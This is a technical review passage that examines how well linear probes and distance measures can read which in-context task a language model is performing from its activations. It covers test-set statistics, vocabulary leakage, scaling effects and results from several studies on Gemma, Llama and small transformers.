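A probe with a perfect held-out score can still make mistakes. If its error rate is *e*, the chance that it makes no errors on *n* independent test items is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *e* gives the largest error rate still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, which is close to 3/*n* for large *n*. Medical researchers use this approximation, called the "rule of three", when a trial finds no cases of a side effect, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains.

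With 350 test items, a perfect score shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.9%. With 225 items, the limit is about 1.3%. These are strong results for the average over all the tasks, but each task has only 25 test items, and a perfect score on those is compatible with an error rate of up to 11%. The three choose-one-of-five tasks, which are the only simple tasks that surface features can't distinguish, together have 75 test items, which gives a limit of about 4%.

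The calculation applies only to prompts like those in the test set and assumes the researcher chose the cell in advance. A probe that is wrong 1% of the time still has about a 10% chance of a perfect score on 225 items. Among 20 such probes with independent errors, the chance that at least one is perfect is nearly 90%. At 95% accuracy on 350 items, the margin of error is a little over 2 points either way, so a difference between 95% and 96% means very little.

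### Keeping words on one side of the split

Held-out prompts often reuse words from the probe's training prompts. If a task has 512 question–answer pairs and each 8-shot prompt draws nine at random (eight examples and one query), the 75 training prompts will contain about 74% of the pairs. The chance that a test prompt contains none of those training pairs is less than one in 100,000.

A probe can memorise which words go with which label. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) tests for this in probes that predict a word's part of speech. It divides the training sentences into two halves, trains the probe on one half, and compares its accuracy on words that occur only in that half with its accuracy on words that occur only in the other. This keeps the two sets of words comparable, whereas comparing words in the training data with words outside it would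 mostly compare common words with rare ones.

A linear probe trained on fixed word embeddings from 50 sentences scored 98.5% on words it had seen and 74.3% on words it hadn't. With 30,000 sentences, the gap shrank from 24 points to about 5. With vectors that also reflected the rest of the sentence, the gap never exceeded 5 points, and it disappeared for a linear probe trained on the full set. Format tokens also have vectors that depend on context, so a probe trained on them probably memorises less than one trained on word embeddings, but 75 prompts per task is a small training set.

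The remedy is to divide the words into two pools, then build the training prompts from one and the test prompts from the other. Acharya and colleagues do this for the query word, which is enough for prompts without examples. In a few-shot prompt, the words in the examples need to be separate too. Even then, some overlap may remain, because different words can share a token. Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that a held-out word's last token may occur in the training words.

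Repeated words are less of a concern when every task draws from the same pool of words. But matched prompts differ only in their answers, so all versions of a prompt should go on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise, the test set would contain near-copies of training prompts.

Task Decodability is particularly sensitive to this because it leaves out one activation at a time and keeps the rest. A prompt's nearest neighbour may well be its twin under another rule, which has almost all the same words but the wrong label. The score could then fall below chance even if the activations contained the rule. Leaving out the twins along with the prompt would solve the problem.

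### The same activations under different measures

An invented example shows how much the result can depend on the measure. Two tasks have activations with 51 dimensions. On the first axis, one task has a mean of +1 and the other a mean of −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The other 50 axes carry information about the query words and have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5 for both tasks, so they don't help tell the tasks apart.

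A linear rule can separate the tasks almost perfectly by ignoring the 50 word axes and checking whether the first number is positive or negative. It makes a mistake only when that number is more than four standard deviations from its task's mean in the wrong direction, which happens about 3 times in 100,000.

A nearest-neighbour classifier does little better than chance on the same data. The squared distance between two activations averages about 2,500, nearly all of it from the word axes, with a standard deviation of about 500. A difference in task adds only 4 to that distance. The 10 nearest neighbours are therefore prompts with similar query words, and about half of them belong to the wrong task.

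The variance ratio is also poor. Each task has a variance of 50 × 25 + 0.0625, or about 1,250, and the squared distance between the means is 4, so the ratio is about 312 per pair. With only 100 activations per task, the measured ratio would fall to about 44, because chance differences along the word axes push the estimated means apart. Two samples of the same task would give about 50, which is barely distinguishable from 44.

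The accuracy of the nearest-centroid rule depends on how well the researcher knows the means. The rule is identical to the best linear rule when it uses the true means, but when the means are estimated from 75 activations per task, small errors on the 50 word axes add up and accuracy drops to about 53%. Reaching 90% would take nearly 30,000 activations per task.

Much of the problem comes from the scale of the axes. The table compares the original activations with a standardised version, in which each axis has been divided by its overall standard deviation:

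| Measure | Original axes | Standardised axes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best linear rule | 99.997% | 99.997% |
| Accuracy of the nearest-centroid rule, with 75 activations per task | about 53% | about 93% |
| Task Decodability, with 100 activations per task | about 51% | about 80% |
| TDNV per ordered pair, with the true means and variances | about 312 | about 13 |

Real activations can be just as lopsided. According to *All Bark and No Bite*, rogue dimensions can make standard distance measures rely on less than 1% of the embedding space, although these dimensions don't dominate the model's behaviour. Yousefi and colleagues therefore standardise their activations before comparing them. Standardising helps less when irrelevant variation is spread over thousands of dimensions, because many small differences can still hide one important one.

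A trained linear probe can have the same problem. If its weights start at zero, the first update on balanced data from two tasks moves them along the difference between the task means, so the probe at first behaves much like the nearest-centroid rule. It needs more updates to learn which axes to ignore. With only 60 or 100 updates, the scale of the activations could affect the score, even though the best possible linear rule doesn't depend on it.

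Whether tasks count as separable therefore depends on the measure. If Task Decodability is low, the tasks' activations lie close together relative to everything else that varies, but a linear probe might still distinguish them. High probe accuracy shows that some combination of dimensions identifies the task, even if that combination accounts for a tiny share of the variation. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement between published results. For example, Li and colleagues report high accuracy for linear probes on list operations, while Han and colleagues find overlap between several logical operators. The two studies also use different tasks and models, so finding out how much of the difference comes from the choice of score would require running both measures on the same activations.

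## Results on simple tasks and list operations

Li and colleagues ran their probes on pre-trained Gemma 3 models without instruction tuning, at 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The probes identified the task almost perfectly across the 14 simple tasks, and their accuracy stayed high across the nine list operations with shared vocabulary. The main findings also held in Qwen3, another model family. Accuracy was lower for list operations than for simple tasks only in a harder test, which applied the probe to a token not used in its training.

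### When the task becomes readable

Every prompt opens with the same "Q:", and attention uses only earlier text, so the activations at the first "Q" and its colon are the same for every task, and a probe there can do no better than guessing. The line break, "A" and colon after the first question can carry information about the input, which would let a probe reach about 43% accuracy on the simple tasks and 22% on the list operations, but the text up to that point does not yet show the rule.

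The probes could reliably identify the task at nearly every format token after the first complete example. One example is enough in principle, because it fits only one task in each set. If the input has five different words and the answer is the third, for instance, the only task that fits is "choose the middle of five". Later examples may well still help the model.

The task also stays readable between answers, which is less expected. At the "Q" of a new question, the model only has to predict a colon, and the rule doesn't help with that. Li and colleagues describe the signal as an inert, sustained sensitivity to the task. They contrast it with the activations that make the model do the task when patched into another prompt. Those activations appear only at certain tokens, mainly the colon before the answer.

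With more examples, the activations at that colon for a given task also generally became less scattered and closer to zero in Gemma 3, though this varied considerably between tasks and models. Less scatter makes tasks easier to tell apart only if the distances between tasks don't shrink just as fast.

### Accuracy by token and layer

The paper shows the accuracies for the 14 simple tasks and the nine list operations in heat maps, not tables. An earlier version includes a table of decoding accuracies at the eighth example. The summary below gives the lowest and highest scores across the layers tested in each model, then the scores at one layer of the largest model. The "question colon" is the colon after "Q", and the "answer colon" is the colon after "A".

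| Model | "Q" | Question colon | Line break | "A" | Answer colon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, 11 layers | 0.811–0.979 | 0.848–0.994 | 0.816–0.992 | 0.899–0.996 | 0.950–0.998 |
| 12B, 16 layers | 0.756–0.980 | 0.869–1.000 | 0.858–0.998 | 0.742–0.998 | 0.905–1.000 |
| 27B, 10 layers | 0.863–0.979 | 0.876–1.000 | 0.829–0.994 | 0.787–0.996 | 0.905–0.996 |
| 27B, layer 29 only | 0.950 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.937 | 0.994 |

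The table doesn't specify its task set. Some of its scores are 0.998, which is impossible with the 350 test activations of the 14 simple tasks, because a single error would give 0.997. The steps between scores suggest a test set of about 500. The scores are therefore a guide to the pattern across tokens and layers, but may not be the values plotted in the heat maps.

Of the 185 combinations of model, layer and token, 147 score at least 0.9. The probe is most reliable on the answer colon, where it never scores below 0.905 in any model. Its lowest score is 0.742, on the "A" just before that colon at layer 32 of the 12B model, while the colon at the same layer scores 1.000. That model has 48 layers, according to the University of Virginia's *Gemma 3 Memory Requirements*, so layer 32 is about two thirds of the way through.

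The probe's scores on "Q" and "A" are generally worst in the later layers, possibly because a colon follows them in every prompt. Late layers prepare the prediction of the next token, so their activations may differ less between tasks when that token is always the same. This can't be the whole explanation, because the line break is always followed by "A" and its scores stay high in the later layers of all three models. The probe's short training could also be a cause.

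The probe's accuracy in the early layers is more suspect than in the late ones because it may depend largely on vocabulary. At layer 2 of the 4B model (the third layer, counting from zero), the probe already scores 0.933 on "Q" and 0.950 on the answer colon. The model seems unlikely to have inferred many rules by then, but attention could easily have carried information about the words to these positions. Recognising kinds of words and their number would be enough for 86% accuracy on the 14 simple tasks.

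Layers 5, 11, 17 and so on were chosen for testing in the 27B model because they can attend to the whole text. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* describes a repeating pattern of five layers that attend back only 1,024 tokens, followed by one layer without that limit. The difference probably matters little here, because an 8-shot prompt made of short word lists has at most a few hundred tokens, so even the restricted layers can attend to all of it.

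### What the averages say about matched tasks

A near-perfect average on the simple tasks gives some evidence about rules. If the accuracy is 99% and every error falls on the three choose-one-of-five tasks, the probe must still be right on about 95% of the prompts for those tasks, where guessing among the three would give 33%. The margin shrinks quickly in weaker cells, and with an average of 94% the same worst case gives 72%.

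The surface baseline for the nine list operations is 56%. Length identifies two of the tasks but doesn't distinguish each of the other seven from at least one other task. A probe that scored 90% overall and made no mistakes on the two tasks that length identifies would be right on (0.9 × 9 − 2)/7, or 87%, of the prompts for the other seven, compared with 43% using length alone.

So if "high" means around 90%, the probe must separate reversing from shifting and first words from last words most of the time, and neither topic nor length can explain that. This is the best evidence in the paper that the activations carry more than vocabulary. Separate accuracies for each group of look-alike tasks would make it stronger. For example, a probe that confused reversal with shifting in lists of three, and so was right half the time on those two tasks, would lose only 11 points of overall accuracy.

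### Moving the probe to another token

A probe trained and tested at the same token can use any clue available there, which might be a trace of the previous answer at "Q" or a sign of the coming answer at the answer colon. Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the same directions identify the task at different tokens. They trained a probe on activations from "Q", the question colon, the line break and "A", then tested it on the answer colon in a separate set of prompts. If the probe still works there, the task identity must lie in roughly the same directions at all of these tokens.

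The experiment used 8-shot prompts and layer 29 of the 27B model, the layer where patching worked best for the largest number of tasks. A printout of the model's structure by Ji (2025), in *Gemma explained*, shows 62 layers and activations of 5,376 numbers, which puts layer 29 just short of halfway. The probe was a logistic regression, the same kind of linear classifier as before, with an L2 penalty. This means that training minimises

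cross-entropy loss + λ Σ ‖*w*(*t*)‖²,

where *w*(*t*) is the weight vector for task *t* and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages large weights, so the probe prefers directions in which the tasks lie far apart and small weights suffice.

This time the 30 tasks came from all three of the paper's collections. Fourteen were simple, ten had longer answers, and six were mixed, applying a different simple task to each item, so that "opponent, iDisk" becomes "ally, Apple". Chance was about 3% over the whole set and 6% among the list operations.

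| Tokens used for training | List operations | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| "Q", question colon, line break, "A" | 0.745 | 1.0 |
| "Q", line break, "A" | 0.807 | 1.0 |

The version without the question colon is a control. Patching from that colon partly works, so the probe's success might have depended on whatever makes patching possible. Leaving the colon out did not lower accuracy, and accuracy on list operations rose by 6 points. Li and colleagues treat the results with and without the colon as comparable, which seems right for a single layer of a single model.

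The probe made no errors on tasks with a single answer. These include choosing the first, middle or last of five words, three tasks that can't be told apart by topic or length. For these three, something tied to the rule therefore appears to lie in the same directions at several tokens.

### Which list operations?

The figure of 0.745 is harder to interpret, because the group behind it is probably not the set of nine. Chance would be 11% for nine tasks, and a chance level of 6% implies 16 or 17. The group may contain all 16 tasks with more than one item in the answer, which would leave exactly the 14 single-answer tasks as the "other" ones. Some of those 16 do better than 0.745, since the probe also identified some of the mixed tasks perfectly, including the one with "ally, Apple".

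The surface baseline for these 16 tasks would be much higher than 56%. Only two pairs of tasks clearly look alike: reversing and shifting three words, and reversing and shifting five words. That leaves 14 distinguishable groups, for a baseline of 14/16, or 88%. If giving three antonyms also looked like rearranging three words, the baseline would be 13/16, or 81%. The measured 74.5% and 80.7% are lower than both baselines.

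A score of 0.745 would be well above the surface baseline for the nine list operations, and would show that some information about the rules carries over between tokens. The same score on the 16 tasks would not show this, because a classifier that knew only word types and lengths could do better. Li and colleagues also fitted probes to the shared-vocabulary tasks alone and saw "qualitatively similar patterns", but they give no numbers for these probes.

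### Why a probe can fail where the information is present

A drop in accuracy at a new token doesn't have to mean that the task is missing there. The activations of different tokens have different averages, because a colon and an "A" start from different embeddings. Suppose that the answer colon's activations equal those of the training tokens plus a fixed shift δ. The score for task *t* then becomes

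*w*(*t*)·(*h* + δ) + *b*(*t*) = [*w*(*t*)·*h* + *b*(*t*)] + *w*(*t*)·δ.

The last term is the same for every prompt but differs between tasks, so it favors some tasks on every prompt. For example, a probe might have to choose between reversing and shifting. At the training tokens, the score for reversal is 1 higher than the score for shifting on every reversal prompt and 1 lower on every shifting prompt, so the probe is 100% accurate. If δ adds 1.5 to this difference, it becomes 2.5 on reversal prompts and 0.5 on shifting prompts. The probe then predicts reversal every time and is right half the time, even though the gap between the two kinds of prompt is still 2.

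A shift of this kind causes more errors on tasks with small margins. Activations for translation and country-to-capital prompts may be so far apart that no realistic shift would make the probe mistake one for the other, whereas those for two ways of rearranging the same list are closer together. This explanation is consistent with the perfect scores on the other tasks and with the 0.994 at layer 29 in the earlier table, where the probe was both trained and tested on the answer colon. Subtracting each token's average activation before the test would show how many of the errors come from such shifts.

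A confusion matrix can also help. It has a row for each true task and a column for each task the probe might predict, so correct answers lie on the diagonal. In Li and colleagues' matrix, the probe identifies many tasks perfectly and makes more errors on some of the list operations. The position of those errors matters more than their number. Errors that swap reversing and shifting within lists of the same length would suggest that the probe had carried over the length rather than the rule. Errors from many rows that fall in one column would point to a shift that favours one task.

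### Large and small directions of variation

The last part of the analysis asks how much of the variation at the answer colon goes into telling tasks apart. It uses principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions along which data vary most. The first principal component is the direction in which the activations are most spread out. The second is the direction with the most remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Keeping only the top 20 replaces an activation *h* with

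*ĥ* = μ + Σ (*u*(*i*)·(*h* − μ)) *u*(*i*), for *i* = 1 to 20,

where μ is the average activation and *u*(*i*) the *i*-th component, a vector of length 1. What remains of the 5,376 numbers is 20 coordinates.

Li and colleagues computed these components from the activations at the answer colon, then measured what share of the probe's weight vectors lay within the top 20. The share was 40–60% for the simple tasks and others that the probe had identified best, and 10–25% for the remaining list operations. Even the lower range is above chance, since a random direction has on average 20/5,376, or about 0.4%, of its squared length in any 20 dimensions, which corresponds to about 6% of its length.

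Reducing the activations to their top 20 components lowered the probe's accuracy on the list operations from 0.745 to 0.348. Accuracy on the other tasks stayed at or near 100% (1.0 in the table, 99.1% in the text). The top 20 components held some of the information that distinguished the list operations, since 0.348 is several times the chance level, but much of it lay in the remaining components.

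Part of this may follow from the choice of tasks. A direction ranks high only if it accounts for a lot of variation across the whole set, and the difference between two similar tasks concerns few of the prompts. Suppose two tasks lie a distance *d* apart along some direction, and the other 28 lie halfway between them. With equal numbers of prompts, the variance that the two tasks create in this direction is

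(2/30) × (*d*/2)² = *d*²/60.

If the set contained only those two tasks, it would be *d*²/4, which is 15 times as much. Adding countries, products and French words to the set lowers the direction's rank, even though the activations for the two tasks stay the same.

The averages of 30 tasks can differ in up to 29 independent directions, so keeping only 20 components also loses some of the differences, unless the averages happen to vary in 20 directions or fewer. Principal component analysis drops the smallest differences, which are likely to be those between tasks with similar words and lengths.

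### Small does not mean unimportant

The model may represent list operations well even though they take up little variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to report two properties of a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, including on new strings, and used both for the same purpose, to produce a yes-or-no output.

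The two properties nevertheless accounted for very different shares of the variance in the network's last internal layer. In the example in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy property accounted for over 50% and the hard one for about 5%. When the 2024 experiment kept only the top two principal components, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy property but at chance on the hard one, where it stayed until at least four components were kept. Anyone who looked only at a plot of the top two would have thought that the network computed just one property.

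Lampinen and colleagues could also reverse the network's answer about the hard property, without changing its answer about the easy one, by adding a multiple of the small direction to the activations. This took a smaller change to the activations than reversing the answer about the easy property, as expected if the hard property's two possible values lie closer together there.

When Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks on a growing number of easy properties, the hard property moved further down the list of components. If something similar happens in Gemma 3, some tasks would be harder to detect partly because topic and format separate most of the 30 tasks so easily. The comparison with the list-operation result is limited, because the small networks were trained to output the properties directly, whereas a language model infers its task from the prompt.

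Difficulty could also have a separate effect. Teaching the network the hard property first narrowed the gap in variance but didn't close it. Lampinen and colleagues attribute part of the remaining gap to a network being able to compute a complicated property in several ways, which spreads the property's variance over more dimensions. Reversal is a more complicated property than the presence of a country name, so a model may well spread it over many directions with little variance each.

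The crowding effect and this kind of spreading predict different results for a principal component analysis of the list operations alone. If other tasks merely crowd the list operations out, removing those tasks should move the differences between the list operations into the top components. If the information is spread thinly because it is complex, much of it should remain outside the top 20 components even without the other tasks.

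## Results when the inputs are matched more closely

The nine list operations have different numbers of words in their inputs and answers. When tasks also have the same length and format, the results become less uniform. Some rules separate clearly in a model's activations, while others are hard to tell apart from prompts with no rule.

### Parts of speech and logical operators

Han and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on their two families of six tasks, normally with four examples per prompt. They measured Task Decodability, the share of activations for which the most common task among the ten nearest neighbours is the correct one. The average was 0.68 for returning the first word of a given part of speech, and 0.43 for applying a logical operator to two binary numbers. Guessing would score 0.17 with six tasks, or 0.14 if the averages include the control class with random answers. The paper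 doesn't specify whether they do. Scores peaked at layer 15 of 32 for parts of speech and layer 13 for operators.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. With ten examples, the noun, pronoun, AND and OR tasks formed distinct clusters, while the adjective, preposition, XOR and XNOR tasks still overlapped with the control class. Adding examples raised the score of every task, but by very different amounts.

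The model was also bad at most of these tasks. With four examples, it gave exactly the right answer 25.5% of the time for parts of speech and 26.2% for operators. It generally did better on the tasks with high decodability. A low decodability score may therefore mean that the model hadn't inferred the rule, in which case no method of reading its activations would find it. A linear probe might also separate some of the tasks that overlap here.

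Han and colleagues then added the rule to the prompt, for example by naming the operator or asking for the first noun:

| Tasks | Prompt | Task Decodability | Accuracy of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Examples only | 0.68 | 25.5% |
| Parts of speech | Examples and the rule | 0.97 | 34.4% |
| Logical operators | Examples only | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| Logical operators | Examples and the rule | 0.90 | 57.2% |

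Stating the rule made the part-of-speech tasks almost perfectly decodable, but the model still got about two thirds of the answers wrong. A decoding score of 0.97 is therefore not evidence that the model can do the task. The score may only reflect the wording of the instruction, as Han and colleagues suspect for the operators.

The preposition task is an exception to the worry about vocabulary. English has few prepositions and few pronouns, and the same ones recur constantly, so a classifier reading the answers could easily identify either task. Yet of the two, only the pronoun task separated well. An obvious clue in the text doesn't always show up in the activation just before the answer, at least not strongly enough for a distance measure to detect it.

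### Could counting ones explain the operators?

Han and colleagues note that AND and OR are the more common logical operators in language, so the model may have learned them better during pretraining. The activations might instead reflect only how many ones the answers contain, a simpler explanation that they don't discuss. The calculations for it below are not theirs.

If the random input digits were evenly balanced between zeros and ones, AND and NOR produced few ones, OR and NAND produced many, and XOR and XNOR produced about as many ones as zeros. The control class would also be about even, assuming its random answers were balanced too. Counting ones would therefore sort the seven classes into three groups, with XOR and XNOR in the same group as the control. This is the same split between easy and hard operators that Han and colleagues found.

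With unlimited examples, a classifier that counted ones perfectly and guessed within each group would be right for 3 out of 7 prompts, or 43%. With fewer examples, the counts overlap more:

| Examples | Answer digits | AND, NOR, OR and NAND, each | XOR, XNOR and control, each | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 32% | 21% | 27% |
| 4 | 20 | 45% | 25% | 36% |
| 10 | 50 | 49% | 31% | 41% |
| Unlimited | – | 50% | 33% | 43% |

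The fair comparison for the measured average of 43% is with counting the ones in four examples, which would give 36% with the control class included, or 42% for the six operators alone. The average also happens to equal the limit for unlimited examples. Depending on how Han and colleagues calculated it, the activations may hold a little more information than the count of ones, or no more.

Han and colleagues found the strongest results for AND, OR, NAND and NOR, both in Llama-3.1-8B and in the other models they tested. All four operators produce an uneven mix of zeros and ones, which also fits the counting explanation. Word frequency can't easily explain the result, because NAND and NOR are rare in ordinary text.

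This doesn't show that the model counts ones, because XOR and XNOR are also harder to infer. With AND, an answer digit is more likely to be one if the first input digit is one, and with NOR it is less likely. With XOR, neither input digit helps predict the answer digit unless the model considers both together. A model that tracked only how single input digits relate to answers would therefore also confuse XOR and XNOR with the control class, even though it had learned something real about the other four rules.

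The two explanations predict different results for AND and NOR. Counting ones can't distinguish these two, so it would score 50% on them, whereas even a simple relation between inputs and answers would separate them. Han and colleagues plot a decodability score for every pair of tasks, but they don't discuss this pair. Good answers on AND and OR wouldn't show which explanation is right either, because a model could apply AND whenever ones were rare and OR whenever they were common. It would then do well on those two operators and badly on NOR and NAND.

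Activations can hold more information than counting provides. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned the first ten layers on the operators, the average score rose to 0.85, about twice what counting could achieve.

### Letters and lists

Jiang and colleagues used 15 examples and easier rules, and found much clearer separation between tasks. Their main model was the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder, chosen because it does well on symbolic tasks. They measured separation with TDNV, which divides the scatter within tasks by the squared distance between task means, so a lower value means clearer separation. For the five letter tasks, such as giving the next or previous letter, TDNV fell through the early layers, was lowest in the middle and rose again towards the end. The curve was also U-shaped for the five list-to-element tasks and for all ten tasks together. A model with random weights had a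 flat curve.

More examples lowered TDNV at every layer. At the layer with the best separation, the scatter within each task shrank roughly in proportion to 1/*K*, where *K* is the number of examples, while the distance between tasks levelled off. To explain this, Jiang and colleagues analysed a single simplified attention layer that averages one vector *a*(*i*) per example with a vector *a*(*q*) for the query:

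*h*(*K*) = [*a*(*q*) + *a*(1) + … + *a*(*K*)] / (*K* + 1).

If the examples are independent, the mean of *h*(*K*) moves *K*/(*K* + 1) of the way from its value without examples to a limit for the task. That is 80% with four examples and 94% with 15. The scatter shrinks as 1/(*K* + 1), so it is just over three times as large with four examples as with 15. This could explain part of the gap between these results and those for the logical operators.

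The calculation works for any property that the model averages over examples, including the share of capital letters, so the shrinking scatter is not evidence that the vector holds a rule. In a more informative experiment, adding new examples improved both accuracy and separation, whereas repeating the same examples changed neither very much. Apparently, lengthening the prompt is not enough to improve them.

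Jiang and colleagues also replaced some of the examples with incorrect ones. As long as fewer than 40% were wrong, the lowest TDNV stayed below 1 and accuracy hardly fell. Above that level, accuracy dropped quickly. When all the examples were wrong, so that inputs and answers were unrelated, the U-shape disappeared. If the wrong answers had the same letter case as the right ones, the loss of the U-shape is good evidence that the separation depended on how inputs and answers were related.

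A wrong example raised TDNV most at the next example, and the effect faded as correct examples followed. An error near the end of the prompt did more damage because fewer correct examples came after it.

A TDNV below 1 is strong evidence that the activations distinguish every pair of tasks. The sum counts each pair twice, so each pair's ratio must be below 0.5, whereas a pair with no detectable difference would have a ratio of about 50. Average accuracy could be high even if "next letter" and "two letters on" were indistinguishable, but the TDNV could not be below 1. Letter case therefore can't explain the result, because it identifies only the capitalising task.

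With a fixed query, however, the answer alone identifies the task. If every prompt ends with "c", the correct answer is "d" for one task, "b" for another and "C" for a third. The activations could therefore differ between the five tasks because they already encode the answer. This is unlikely to be the main explanation in the middle layers, because applying the model's final output step to those activations rarely gave the correct answer. A better test would use many queries, with the same ones for every task.

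### Visual puzzles

*ConceptARC at Scale* finds a similar change across layers in a much larger set of tasks, 1,600 visual puzzles. Each puzzle has a layout, such as markers scattered around a rectangle, and an action, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects. The paper measures how often a puzzle lies closer to one that shares a given property than to one that doesn't, so chance is 50%.

The activations came from Qwen3.5-27B, at the closing bracket of the third example. In the early layers, the puzzles separated most strongly by layout. Separation by action rose from 61.6% to a peak of 73.4% at layer 39, compared with 62.5% for layout, then fell to 70.5% at the final layer.

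Under the strictest matching for visual similarity, the peak fell only from 73.4% to 71.6%. A comparison based on measured visual features, without the model, reached 60.0% under the same matching. The model's activations therefore add about 12 points that those features don't explain. In the early and late layers, matching lowered the separation by action much more, so a high value there is weaker evidence of what the model has inferred.

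A score of 73.4% means that the puzzle with the same action was the closer one in that share of comparisons, so the puzzles group fairly loosely by action. These percentages aren't comparable with a probe's decoding accuracy. Each puzzle's vector is also an average over eight sets of examples, and the vector from a single prompt would probably be noisier.

However, puzzles that share an action can have different rules. One may recolour everything inside a container, and another everything above a line. The grouping therefore suggests that the model represents something common to several rules, which can't be tested with a set of unrelated tasks.

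### Two copying tasks that only the rule separates

The best-matched pair of tasks comes from small models trained for the purpose. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, trained two-layer transformers to copy either the first or the last symbol of a five-symbol string. The model has to infer the task from four examples. If the examples include "kqzbn:k" and "fhdsi:f", the right answer to "jaegm:" is "j". Both tasks use strings of random symbols from the same set of 50. Every answer is one symbol, and neither task favours any symbol, so the surface baseline is 50%, the same as chance.

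Bruijns and colleagues compared two training orders. In the balanced order, each task made up half of the data throughout. In the imbalanced order, 90% of the data initially came from the task of copying the last symbol, and the mixture gradually moved to equal shares. All 100 models trained in the imbalanced order reached at least 90% accuracy on new prompts for both tasks, compared with 22 of the 100 balanced models. The other 78 balanced models never learned to tell the tasks apart on new prompts and in effect chose between the first and last symbol at random.

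They then trained linear probes on the activations at the final colon, using 500 new prompts per task. Task identity was strongly readable only in the later layers of the imbalanced models. The cosine similarity between the two tasks' activations, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, was close to 0 in those models and close to 1 in the balanced ones. The comparison left out balanced models that had not learned both tasks, and the remaining ones were about 99% accurate, so they clearly distinguished the two rules even though a probe at the colon could not easily read which one applied.

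A patching experiment suggests that the information was in the key vectors of the second attention layer. Attention compares a search vector, computed from the current token, with a key vector for each token available to it. Bruijns and colleagues changed the answers in a prompt's examples to follow the other rule, ran the model on the changed prompt, and then restored parts of the second attention layer from the original run. In the balanced models, restoring the keys recovered over 99% of the lost accuracy on both tasks, and restoring the search vectors recovered none.

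The colon's search vector comes from the colon's own activation, so the information that decided between the first and last symbol was probably at other tokens, most likely those of the final string. These tokens come after the examples, which means the first attention layer could already have brought them evidence about the rule. The second layer then copies the chosen symbol to the colon, but a "j" on its own doesn't show whether it came first or last in its string. Probing the symbols of the final string would test this explanation.

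The imbalanced models used two partly separate routes. Restoring the keys recovered 81% of the lost accuracy for copying the first symbol and 39% for copying the last. Restoring the input to the second layer's feed-forward block recovered 55% for the first symbol and 89% for the last. If each task's result reaches the colon by a different route, a linear probe could detect that difference there.

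The order in which a model learned its tasks can therefore change how easily they can be read from its activations, even if it ends up performing them equally well. The order also affected later training. When Bruijns and colleagues taught the models to refuse one of the copying tasks, the balanced models temporarily refused much of the other one as well. Large language models learn from a far messier mixture than two alternating tasks, so it is hard to predict which of the two cases a given pair of tasks would resemble.

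### Markov chains over the same ten states

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* extends the shared vocabulary to dozens of tasks. A two-layer transformer reads a sequence of states and predicts the next one. Every sequence uses the same ten states but comes from one of *K* Markov chains, each with its own probabilities for moving between states. The task is the chain that produced the sequence.

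The chains differ in how often they visit each state, so these frequencies are a clue to the chain, as the number of ones is in the binary answers. When *K* was small, the network first used the frequencies to recognise the chain, and later in training it also used which state follows which. High separability alone would not have shown which information the network was using.

There is a mathematical reason why the second kind is harder to represent. Suppose a network turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector by a linear rule, *Ax*(*i*) + *Bx*(*i*−1), and then averages over the sequence. The average is

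*A* · (average of the current states) + *B* · (average of the previous states).

Both averages depend only on how often each state occurs, so they lose the information about which states go together. To keep that information, the network has to combine the two states nonlinearly before averaging. In the trained transformer, the first feed-forward block did this, and the second attention layer averaged the results into one vector. By the same reasoning, averaging linear functions of the inputs and answers in worked examples could preserve their vocabulary, but not which answer belonged to which input.

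With 64 chains, these averaged vectors formed a diffuse cloud early in training and well-separated clusters later. Clusters also formed with up to 128 chains. Patching a vector from one chain into a sequence from another made the network predict according to the first chain.

The experimenters also tested whether the vectors represented the identity of the chain or just summarised which states followed which. They trained a linear decoder for each of the two and put its loss on a scale:

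relative loss = (*L* − *L*(own)) / (*L*(other) − *L*(own)).

Here *L* is the decoder's loss on the transformer's vectors, *L*(own) is its loss on vectors optimised for the same purpose, and *L*(other) its loss on vectors optimised for the other purpose. A value below 1 means the transformer's vectors hold more of the information than one would expect as a by-product. The value was below 1 for chain identity, as long as the number of chains was small enough for the size of the vector, and always above 1 for the transition statistics. The vectors therefore seem to have represented the task itself.

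But the network had been trained on all of these chains. When trained on more than about 94 chains, it first learned a different method, which was to predict the next state from what had followed earlier occurrences of the current state in the same sequence. This method works even for a new chain and doesn't require the network to identify the chain.

### When tasks overlap or share an algorithm

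Han and colleagues also trained small transformers on artificial tasks, which let them vary how closely the tasks were related. In the basic version, each input *x* consists of 16 random numbers, and the output is *y* = *w*·*x* plus a little noise. In each of the four tasks, only four of the 16 weights in *w* can be nonzero, and no two tasks share any of these positions. Inputs and outputs have the same distributions in every task, so only the relation between them can identify the task.

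Working out the weights takes about four examples if the four positions that matter are known, and may take as many as 16 if they aren't. Early in training, the activations for all four tasks overlapped, and the model's errors resembled those of a method that uses all 16 positions. The activations for one task then formed their own cluster, and errors on that task fell sharply. The other three tasks separated later, again with a drop in errors.

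The four tasks are equally difficult by design, so a task that separates earlier than another isn't necessarily easier. In one repeat run, all four improved together.

While three of the tasks still shared a cluster, replacing an activation with the average for another task in that cluster had little effect on the errors, but using the average for a task outside the cluster raised them sharply. At that stage, the model apparently treated the three tasks as one.

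In another version, four tasks used overlapping positions in one half of the input, and four more did the same in the other half. The two groups separated after about five passes through the training data, but the tasks within each group stayed mixed. Han and colleagues conclude that language models may similarly fail to separate tasks that overlap in meaning. Training ran for 50 passes, which may have been too few to establish this. In a version with six tasks that didn't overlap, four stayed mixed until around the 300th pass.

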